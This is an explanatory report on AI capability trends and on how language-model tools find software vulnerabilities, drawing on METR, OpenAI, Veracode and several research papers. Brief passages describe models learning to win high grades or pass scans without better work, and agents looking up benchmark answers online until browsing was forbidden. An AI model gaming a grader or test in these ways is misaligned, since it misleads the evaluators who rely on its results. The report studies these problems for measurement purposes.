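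The test covers only one invention and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. It also measures something different from METR's assessment. A model that can't carry out a project alone may still save researchers a great deal of time if they choose the experiments and check the results. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers told it of "signs of life" that suggest this could soon change.

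## Skills and settings where gains have been small

Models have improved much less at choosing experiments and checking results than at programming, so researchers still do those two jobs themselves. The third position in the dispute is that progress is real but uneven, and that whether gains continue or level off depends on the skill.

A model can do very well at one kind of work and poorly at another. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

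Combined scores can hide differences between skills. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, and scores on WeirdML, an outside benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, did not accelerate.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a few tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

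The hard part of designing an evaluation is deciding what to measure, which takes judgment. A program can check that the evaluation's code runs, but not whether researchers would learn anything useful from the result or whether a model could pass by taking a shortcut.

The designs seem to have improved while the number of useful ones stayed at zero. According to Faisal, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task a year ago, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would need before using a design themselves.

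The rate of this improvement is unknown. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are too coarse to yield a doubling time, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's researchers also describe their agents' research judgment as weak but improving, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later.

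### Why slow or unclear feedback makes training hard

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a set of tests can score eight attempts at a bug fix in seconds. If a researcher needs an hour to judge one evaluation design, scoring eight attempts at each of 1,000 design tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work.

Scores from people are also less consistent. If two researchers disagree about a design, the reward depends partly on which of them graded it, so the model learns partly from chance.

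In other kinds of work, feedback on a decision comes too late. A team may need a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If the project fails, the cause may be a mistake in the code or a shortage of computing power, so the failure is only weak evidence that the direction was wrong.

Developers can use another language model to grade the work, which is fast and cheap. But the model being trained then learns to produce whatever gets a high grade, which may be a confident explanation rather than a sound design. Past some point, more training could raise the grades without improving the work.

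In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) argues that the easier part of research judgment is predicting which improvements from small experiments will also help in a large training run. Researchers eventually do the large run, so a model can learn from the results. The harder part is knowing whether the number that improved reflects what people want, and there is no quick test of that.

ronbodkin built a forecast in which AI improves at the harder part only a sixth as fast as at the easier one. It predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in February 2029. With equal rates, the same forecast gives June 2027. The factor of six is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the exercise is useful because it shows that one slow skill can delay progress by 20 months without stopping it.

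Training on checkable tasks also improves some skills that can't be checked automatically. The main open question for the third position is how far this improvement carries over. If it carries over well, judgment should improve as programming has, but later. Otherwise, the gap between the two will keep growing.

But a lack of feedback doesn't explain every weakness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of those checks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. Tests can check much of that code, so models aren't necessarily good at everything a machine can check. The agents may fail more often at the inference tasks because they are harder or longer than the training-run checks.

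### Benchmark horizons and real work

OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are estimates of this gap at an 80% success rate.

Naam estimates a model's benchmark time horizon by converting its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. Naam then uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to estimate workplace horizons, which are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios between benchmark and workplace horizons imply that the same models have benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively.

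The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of November 18. OpenAI grouped the tasks that its researchers had delegated to agents by how long each would take a person. It then estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below give the success rates that The Rundown AI reports, and the last two are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to them:

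| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimates treat every task in a group as having the same length (2.8 or 5.7 hours). The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are much shorter than these tasks, although the October figure agrees with Naam's.

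If the estimates are about right, the 50% horizon in real work doubled every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. These data therefore look like rapid progress at a 50% success rate but close to a plateau at 80%.

OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks that agents are good at, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. Or they may have begun to trust agents with harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

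Critics have replied to Naam that some tasks in real use may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to use a file it can't open. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but shortens the 50% horizon by only about a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

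Impossible tasks could explain why the 80% horizon barely moved while the 50% horizon grew, but this is a guess until someone counts them. Some of them would also matter to users, since a good assistant should notice when a request can't work and say so.

Critics also question whether the Epoch index is the right starting point. Horizons grow exponentially with the index, so a small error in the index produces a large error in the horizon. METR's horizons are uncertain too, but even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

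Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but that can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with the same models in use. Anthropic's lead could matter for Naam's separate comparison, which uses the best models overall. Naam puts their benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

Anthropic has published less detailed data, which Naam criticizes. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The rise suggests rapid change in real work, but it can't be converted into a horizon.

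The difference in whose time is measured may matter more than any of these objections. METR's task lengths are for someone new to a project, who may take 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's lengths are for its own researchers, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the ratio would fall from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

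So Naam's ratios probably exaggerate how far benchmarks overstate ability. They are still a useful warning to anyone who sees "a work week" on METR's chart and expects to hand over a week of their own work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

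Agents that fail this often can still be worth using. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. A failed attempt wastes little of a researcher's time if they can spot it quickly, but someone who can't tell good work from bad may have to redo the task to find out whether the agent got it right.

### Whether AI-written code is secure

In software security, the main evidence for a plateau comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools. It gives models 80 coding tasks that each have a secure and an insecure solution. The instructions describe what the code should do but don't mention security. Veracode then scans the code for the type of flaw the task could produce, and the model passes if the scan finds none.

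In Veracode's security tests of code written by language models, the average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% in July 2026, when *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) reported that security had "stalled". By then, Veracode had tested more than 100 models, and nearly all the code they wrote had correct syntax. GPT-5.5 had the highest security score in the latest round, at 68%, and six of the 11 models on the leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%.

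Veracode chose tasks in which a particular mistake was possible. Such mistakes aren't possible in much ordinary code, so a 44% failure rate doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code has a vulnerability.

An average over models can also stay flat while the best models improve, because it gives a little-used model as much weight as a leading one and may include old results. Veracode describes the 56% as an average across four rounds of testing since the program began. If it pools all the rounds, new results can hardly change it. For example, adding 11 models that average 66% to 100 that average 55% would raise the overall average only to 56%.

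That is only part of the explanation, because the newer models are not much better as a group. Based on the published scores, the 11 models on the July leaderboard averaged between 53% and 60%. The change from 55% to 56% is too small to interpret. Veracode reports averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models, which can't combine to give 56%, so it must have used different sets of models or weighted them differently.

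The best scores did rise for a while. A Veracode executive writes in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for earlier generations. This jump barely moved the average. If the tests were comparable, GPT-5.5's 68% means that the top score had not risen since GPT-5. The July results are too old to include GPT-6 Astra.

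The average combines very different results for different flaws, as Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) shows:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with an unsafe method | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's text can change a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs a user's text as code | 15% |
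| Log injection | A user's text can forge entries in a log file | 12% |

Safe database commands follow a standard pattern that a model can learn and repeat. Avoiding the last two flaws depends more on knowing where a piece of text came from and what the rest of the program has done to it. A model that sees only a fragment of a program may assume that another part has already made the text safe. The scan could then record a failure even though the code would be harmless in some real programs.

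The executive blames the flat average on training data. Models learn from public code that contains both safe and unsafe examples, including programs made insecure on purpose for students to practice on. The executive argues that because this code changes little, the security of the code models write also changes little.

The GPT-5 results count against that explanation. All the versions presumably learned from much the same public code, but the reasoning versions passed at least 70% of the time, while a version without reasoning passed 52%. The executive suggests that reasoning helped, and that secure examples in OpenAI's later training may have helped too. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough, since reasoning models in the 2026 report averaged 56%, only five points more than the others.

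A simpler explanation is that developers have not rewarded models much for security. An insecure function can pass the tests used in reinforcement learning as easily as a secure one, so this training does not favor secure code. Yet Veracode's method shows that a program can check for at least some of these flaws. If this explanation is right, a company could raise its models' scores by adding such scans to training, though the models might learn to pass the scans without writing much safer code.

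"Plateauing" is therefore a fair description of the average security of code that models write when nobody asks for security, at least up to July 2026, but not necessarily of language models in general. Veracode has a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement recommends its own product for fixing flaws. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but not to dismiss them.

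### Writing secure code and finding flaws

A model may introduce a vulnerability while writing a working program, then recognize the same vulnerability when asked to look for one. Veracode's test measures what models do by default, which is relevant to ordinary programming because, as the executive notes, developers rarely mention security in their requests. The executive also says that mentioning it would dramatically improve the results, which suggests that models can write more secure code than they do by default.

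By contrast, a model that analyzes code is asked about security from the start, so it can spend all of its reasoning on security. It can often read the rest of the project to find out where a piece of text came from. For some flaws, it can also run the program to test whether the problem is real, and developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in training.

There is evidence that models are much better at finding flaws. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists vulnerability discovery among the kinds of work where progress is easy to verify and agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Veracode's average stayed near 55% for much of the period when agents reached that level, so it is poor evidence that progress in finding flaws has stalled.

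METR also found that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modeling adversaries. A code analysis tool needs some of both to decide whether an attacker could realistically use a flaw and how much damage that would do. Models may therefore improve faster at finding possible flaws than at judging which ones matter.

Veracode's results are more relevant to how many flaws there will be to find. Veracode reports that AI now writes about half of the new code in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools. Suppose a team's programs contain 100 flaws and its analysis tool finds 90. If the team uses AI to write twice as much code of the same quality, there will be 200 flaws, and the tool will miss 20 instead of 10. To still miss only 10, it would have to find 95% of them.

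## How AI code analysis works and how its errors are counted

A code analysis tool can miss a flaw because the language model wrongly classified the code as safe, or because the surrounding software never gave the model that code. A better model helps only in the first case. Following a scan from beginning to end helps show which errors depend on the model.

### From a folder of code to a report

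Tools differ in the details, but most of them divide the work roughly like this:

| Step | What the language model does | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Ranks files by how likely they are to hold a flaw | Lists the files, or finds every use of a risky function |
| Forming a suspicion | Reads the code and names a possible flaw | Searches the project and supplies files |
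| Tracing | Works out whether an attacker could reach the flaw | Shows which parts of the program call which |
| Testing | Writes an input or test that should trigger the flaw | Runs it in isolation and records what happens |
| Ranking | Estimates how much damage the flaw could do | Converts the estimate to a standard severity level |
| Reporting | Describes the flaw and proposes a fix | Merges duplicates and delivers the report |

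A large project has too much code for a model to read at once, so the tool has to choose what to read first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, had the model score each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest scores. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page describes a tool that first writes a threat model, which users can correct. The threat model summarizes where attackers could get in, which parts of the system trust each other and what data need protection. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, instead use ordinary software to look for code that resembles past vulnerabilities. Across 15 programs, the software found about 745,000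 candidates and discarded 60% of them before any model read them.

If an AI tool skips the flawed code when choosing what to read, no later step can find the flaw. The security training site PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on one unpublished flaw. Leading models found it in some runs but not others, and one autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours. A simple harness that took a model through the project file by file found it every time, and almost every model recognized the flaw once it reached the right file.

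Next, the model reads the code and looks for ways it could go wrong. In the online shop example, it might find that the invoice page never checks whose invoice it is showing. Valentine (2025), in *On Recent AI Model Progress*, says this is difficult because the model must navigate a large project, infer what the project is supposed to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Valentine also found that models kept reporting "potential" problems, even when told to report only those an attacker could use.

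Models can miss a flaw because they don't recognize a project's own functions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 50 cases in which a program never releases memory it has reserved. In one case, both agents searched a file of more than 17,000 lines and missed the project's own function for reserving memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, the share of flaws found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

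Models may also stop looking for flaws too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that the models it tested typically found only three or four flaws in a file that contained nine.

The model then traces data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, looking for checks along the way. This step is needed because a flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Claude Code judged a function safe because a later line released the memory, although the function could end before reaching that line. If the model instead overlooks a check that makes the input harmless, it produces a false report.

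The model can then check a possible flaw by running the program. Wu and colleagues' system reported 2,933 possible flaws in 14 projects and tried to confirm 2,125 of them, leaving 808 untested. For 644, the test produced a crash or another sign of the flaw. The system rejected 1,099, and for the other 382 it gave a plausible argument but found no such sign. A test can fail just because the tool couldn't build the program or reproduce the right conditions. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, a finding that fails this step stays in the results as unvalidated, with a record of what the tool tried.

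Ranking bugs by severity takes some knowledge of how people use the software. Carlini and colleagues found that professional reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. They concentrated on memory errors, however, and agreement could be lower where the damage depends on a company's business. OpenAI says in *Codex Security now in research preview* that it cut exaggerated severity ratings by more than 90%, so they had presumably been common.

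Many systems for tracking flaws assume a flaw is fixed when it disappears from a scan. But a model may have missed it, as Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) points out, and the next scan that finds it will then open a duplicate ticket.

### Rule-based scanners and fuzzers

Older tools do parts of this work without a language model. A rule-based scanner searches for patterns written by experts, such as a user's text entering a database command without a safety check. It is fast and gives the same result each time, but it finds only what its rules describe, and those rules cover little of a project's own conventions. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, gave 6,345 warnings about possibly missing values in one multimedia project that Li and colleagues tested. Most of them came from functions that always return a value under the project's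 conventions.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but the fuzzer must first happen to generate an input that causes one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that people have fuzzed heavily for years. Only a very unusual video file triggered the flaw, so reading the code could reveal it more easily than random trials.

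### Flaws that a program can check

Memory errors are the clearest example of flaws that a machine can check. Developers can build a test version of a program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The model only has to produce an input that triggers AddressSanitizer. Anthropic sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

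An alarm doesn't always mean that attackers can use the flaw. PentesterLab describes how a model crashed zlib, a compression library, and then worked out that the crash required a state that was unlikely in practice. Other flaws cause no crash. A program that runs an attacker's command may appear to work normally, so the tester has to decide beforehand what would count as evidence.

To tell whether a permission check is missing, as in the earlier payroll example, a reviewer has to know who was supposed to have access, and no test can replace that knowledge. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security firm SRLabs names logins, permissions, approvals and payments as areas where code that looks correct can be dangerous, because a reviewer has to know what the code's owners intended.

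Flaws that let one user reach another's records are hard to judge. Claude Code reported 59 of them in Semgrep's test of 11 web applications, and 13 were real. Many of the others looked correct at first, so Semgrep's staff had to test most of them against the running applications. The share of reports that were real ranged from all ten in one application to none of seven in another.

A program can keep checking for some of these flaws once people write down the rule the code must follow. For example, the shop's developers could add a test in which one customer requests another's invoice and must get an error. A model could draft such tests, but if it infers the rule from faulty code, it may write a test that treats the fault as correct behavior.

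### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports:

precision = real flaws reported / all reports

recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws

Suppose a project has 100,000 pieces of code, of which 100 contain a flaw. A tool with 80% recall reports 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 sound pieces, it makes 999 false reports. Only about 7% of its 1,079 reports are real, because the project has so much more sound code than flawed code.

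Now add a second check that keeps 90% of the real reports and rejects 95% of the false ones:

| | Real reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 80 | 999 | 7% | 80% |
| After the second check | 72 | 50 | 59% | 72% |

The second check reduces the number of reports that someone has to read from 1,079 to about 122, but it wrongly rejects eight reports of real flaws. Improving only the first check raises precision much less. Precision reaches only 8% if the first check's recall rises to 90%, and 14% if its false reports are halved.

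The second check works this well only if it catches the first one's mistakes, and a model that reviews its own reasoning may repeat them. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting system in which about 80% of the raw findings were false. Adding an agent whose only job was to disprove findings reduced that to about 60%. If the agent kept every real finding, it rejected about 63% of the false ones, far fewer than the 95% in the example.

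Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. If 1,000 of the 100,000 pieces held a flaw, the first check alone would give 800 real reports and 990 false ones, a precision of 45%. A tool can therefore look much better on a deliberately flawed practice project than on mature software. Its precision will also tend to fall as a team fixes the flaws it finds, even though the tool hasn't changed.

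### Measurements of precision and recall

Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 reports from their 2025 test by hand. Only 14% of Claude Code's reports and 18% of Codex's were real. Both agents used models that are now well out of date, and Semgrep sells its own scanner. The test is still useful because it used large applications that people run.

Li and colleagues measured recall too. They collected 265 known vulnerabilities from real C, C++ and Java projects and gave each tool the whole project, not just the flawed function. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026. Combining the published results for the different types of flaw gives these totals:

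| Code | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (110 flaws) | Codex | 60% | 40% |
| | Claude Code | 59% | 27% |
| | CodeQL | 14% | 1% |
| Java (155 flaws) | Codex | 64% | 52% |
| | Claude Code | 82% | 33% |
| | CodeQL | 14% | 10% |

Both agents found far more flaws than the rule-based scanner. On Java, Claude Code had higher recall but lower precision than the other agent, so the better choice depends on whether a team worries more about missing flaws or wasting time on false alarms.

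The precision figures are rough. The researchers counted any report in a vulnerable file that didn't match the known flaw as false, although it could have been another real flaw. But they counted only reports involving files with a known flaw. As in the worked example, precision would probably be lower in ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

The second part of the study used current versions of 24 open-source projects and modules. Codex made about 44 reports, about nine of them false, while Claude Code made about 131, about 103 of them false. Codex also graded the reports, which could have favored its own, but people checked 621 of its judgments across the tools and agreed with 94%. This part couldn't measure recall because nobody knew how many flaws the code contained. Codex may therefore have been more accurate or just more reluctant to report anything doubtful.

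### Results that change from run to run

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two scans of the same code can diverge after any small choice. *Agentic Security* (2026) compares these choices to biased coin tosses. If a scan involves 500 choices and each has a 99% chance of being repeated in a second scan, the two scans will match at every step less than 1% of the time. Scans that differ may still reach the same conclusions.

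This makes it worthwhile to scan the same code several times. If a single run finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run independently has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, five runs will find it 83% of the time. But a model may consistently miss some flaws. If it has a 60% chance of finding each of half the flaws in any run and never finds the rest, a single run still finds 30% of all the flaws on average, but five runs find only 49%, and no number of runs will find more than half.

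Repeated runs also produce more false reports. If each run wrongly flags a random 1% of the sound code, five runs produce nearly five times as many false reports as one. A team could remove nearly all of these errors by keeping only the findings that at least three of the five runs agree on. But it would also lose most of the flaws that are hard to find, since a flaw that each run has a 30% chance of finding will be found by three or more runs only 16% of the time.

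In an early measurement, described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code with a known flaw. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and produced 28 false reports. At 8% per run, a 90% chance of finding the flaw would require 28 independent runs, which would also produce about eight false reports at the same rates. When Heelan gave the model almost four times as much code, it found the flaw in only one of 100 runs.

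Coding agents also give different results when the same scan is repeated. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical scans of one application gave 3, 6 and 11 findings. Stronger models have not removed the problem. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings.

Wu and colleagues made the most detailed measurement by scanning Pillow, an image-handling library, ten times with the small model GPT-5 mini. Each scan reported a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147, but the findings themselves varied. Together the scans reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one. If every finding had the same chance of appearing in each independent scan, fewer than one would be expected to appear in all ten. The model's results were therefore consistent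 for some pieces of code and almost random for others. On average, three scans recovered 76% of the 243 findings and five recovered 86%.

All ten scans together found only four of the 21 flaws later disclosed in that version of Pillow. A typical scan found one, so repetition raised recall from about 5% to 19%. The harness passed only five of the 21 flaws to the model. It had no suitable rule for some of the other 16, missed others and filtered out two. Without changes to the harness, even a perfect model could not have exceeded 24% recall.

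A finding that recurs across repeated scans is more likely to be real, though it isn't certain to be. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude models, each of which scanned ten small projects five times. The researchers work at Snyk, which sells a rule-based scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference. Of the 158 model findings that matched the reference, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other findings appeared in only one.

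Two of the other findings show that repeating a scan can't establish whether a reported flaw is real. In one project, all 25 scans wrongly reported a database flaw in a function that only imitated a database and so could do no harm. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw that was probably real, although Snyk's scanner had missed it.

A model can also be consistent because it misses the same flaw every time. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. Each add-on had one known flaw. Across five prompts, each run three times, recall ranged from 35% for the weakest model to 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent, giving the same result in all three runs 95% of the time, partly because it kept missing the same flaws. No model found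 the flaw in one of the add-ons in any of the 90 scans of it.

### Why recall on real software is hard to know

Calculating recall requires a complete list of the flaws, which nobody has for a large real program. False reports are easy to notice because someone has to deal with them, but a missed flaw may stay hidden until an attacker uses it.

Researchers can estimate recall, the share of a program's flaws that a tool finds, by scanning an old version of the program and counting how many of the flaws disclosed since then the tool finds. Wu and colleagues did this with 64 flaws in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. The best single configuration found 52%, and 21 of the flaws were missed by every tool in the comparison. Even the 52% may overstate recall, because the list leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which are probably harder to find on average.

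Repeated scans offer another way to estimate the total number of flaws. If two scans find 100 flaws each and 50 of them are the same, each scan seems to have found half of the total, which suggests that there are about 200. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. But the method assumes that a flaw found by one scan is no more or less likely to be found by the other, and it can't count flaws that every scan misses. Wu and colleagues used a related method to estimate that their Pillow scans could eventually report about 302 locations, but they stress that this is not an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities.

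A scan with no findings is therefore only weak evidence that code is safe. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a tool would find such a flaw half the time. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to 11%. A second clean scan would lower it to about 6% if the two scans missed flaws independently, but would hardly change it if the model consistently missed the same kind of flaw.

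Benchmarks come with a list of the flaws in their code, but a high score on one may mean little. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68% on one set of examples to 3% on a more realistic set. Some tests also leave out sound code. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), every function in the test set is vulnerable, so precision is automatically 100% and a program that called everything vulnerable would get a perfect score.

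A model tested on a published flaw may remember the answer, because its training data may include the original code, the corrected version and articles about the flaw. Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. Neef and colleagues saw some agents do this in early trials and had to forbid browsing. All of Li and colleagues' 265 flaws came from public collections, so memory may have helped in that study too.

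Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to flaws that nobody had reported. A model can't have memorized those, but its recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many it missed. Flaws disclosed after a model's training allow a fairer test, as long as the model can't look them up. But they soon go out of date, because the next model may have learned about them in training. If that model scores higher, the gain may come from better analysis or from having seen the answers.

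## How vulnerability finding has changed from one model generation to the next

In March 2025, Valentine, a founder of the code-scanning company ZeroPath, reported that new models had almost stopped improving the company's tool, although their benchmark scores kept rising. If code analysis had reached a plateau, results from the 21 months since then should show little improvement.

### The ZeroPath report and its replies

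ZeroPath started in June 2024 with a scanner that ran partly on GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out soon afterwards, and switching to it helped so much that the company's own test began to saturate. The new model made fewer basic mistakes and judged severity better. The next two versions of Sonnet, from October 2024 and February 2025, brought a small gain and then a smaller one, and OpenAI's early reasoning models brought none. ZeroPath's scanner kept improving in those months, but only because its engineers improved the software around the model.

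One of Valentine's three explanations was that AI companies had trained their models on the test questions, deliberately or not. Nearly every benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic cited at their launches had public questions, and training on them carried little legal risk. Valentine thought this was only part of the answer.

Benchmarks may also test the wrong thing. Most resemble school exams, with short, self-contained questions, while a security reviewer has to keep track of a large project for hours. Intelligence tests help predict how people will do at work partly because people don't train for them. Scores become less predictive when developers train a model with the test in mind.

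Valentine also suspected that training teaches models to sound clever, which would explain why they kept reporting "potential" problems. Someone chatting with an assistant may like to hear about them all, but an engineer responsible for thousands of products doesn't have time for them. A smarter model might only make such reports harder to recognize.

Some evidence pointed against widespread cheating. The search company Kagi tests models on questions that it says are not online, and its ranking in early 2025 looked much like the public ones. The February version of Sonnet scored 53%, up from 44% for the October version. A Google DeepMind employee said the company works hard to keep test questions out of its training data. But he or she admitted that the company tunes its models toward well-known benchmarks, and thought that most benchmarks no longer predicted usefulness.

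A developer of a similar security tool had also gained nothing from OpenAI's reasoning models, but considered all three versions of Sonnet big releases. The developer had not yet adapted the prompts to the reasoning models and couldn't tell whether the models or the prompts were the problem. Others pointed out that early reasoning models performed poorly on long jobs without a harness designed for them, and that AI companies had probably put less effort into security than into programming.

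ZeroPath's evidence also had gaps. Its own test had begun to saturate in 2024, and the company had not tried GPT-4.5 because it cost too much. In the discussion, Valentine conceded that the original wording had exaggerated the problems with newer models and that the February version of Sonnet was better, though underwhelming. Valentine still thought the scanner's results were levelling off below the standard of a human professional.

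### Progress that a tool may not show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimates time horizons for security tasks, much as METR does for software. Its measurements cover the period of ZeroPath's stall. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

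If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown about 2.4-fold in the half year before Valentine's report and ninefold in 15 months. The trend was fitted to the whole period, so growth could have been slower at the start. The trend therefore doesn't prove that models were improving at security work in early 2025, but it makes a general halt unlikely.

A code analysis tool may gain little at first from steady progress in models, because a finding is useful only if several steps all go right. Suppose that confirming a flaw takes five steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes all five only 3% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes all five 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59%. The first 20-point improvement per step raises the overall success rate by 14 points and the second raises it by 42, so steady progress on each step can look like little change followed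 by a sudden improvement.

Firefox shows a similar pattern. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in the browser each month throughout 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had tried models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risky parts of the code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical, which matches Valentine's experience. The flat count for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about that year's models, because Mozilla was not yet using them on a large scale.

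Models did well at hacking competitions in 2025, which consist of self-contained puzzles. In one of the year's hardest, GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. These results alone don't establish whether that skill carried over to real code.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the first large hauls

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 brought better evidence about real code. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model a simulated computer with the latest versions of open-source projects and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They did not build a harness for security work or tell the model how to use the tools. The model found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the researchers confirmed.

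Some of these vulnerabilities were in programs that fuzzers had tested for years. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then found a security fix in the record of past changes and looked for other places where the same mistake hadn't been fixed. Human researchers also use this method, which a fuzzer can't carry out.

The total of 500 flaws depends on how much code Opus 4.6 searched, so it doesn't show how much better the model was than its predecessors. But nobody had reported these flaws before, which is evidence against the claim that newer models only do well on published tests.

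Anthropic then chose Firefox as a harder target. Opus 4.6 could reproduce many old Firefox flaws, but it might have remembered them from training. When the researchers asked for new ones, it reported the first after 20 minutes. Anthropic says the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Of these, 14 were high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The model went through nearly 6,000 files and reported 112 real bugs, including the 22 vulnerabilities.

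Opus 4.6 was much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it succeeded twice, and only in a test version of the browser without some of its normal protections.
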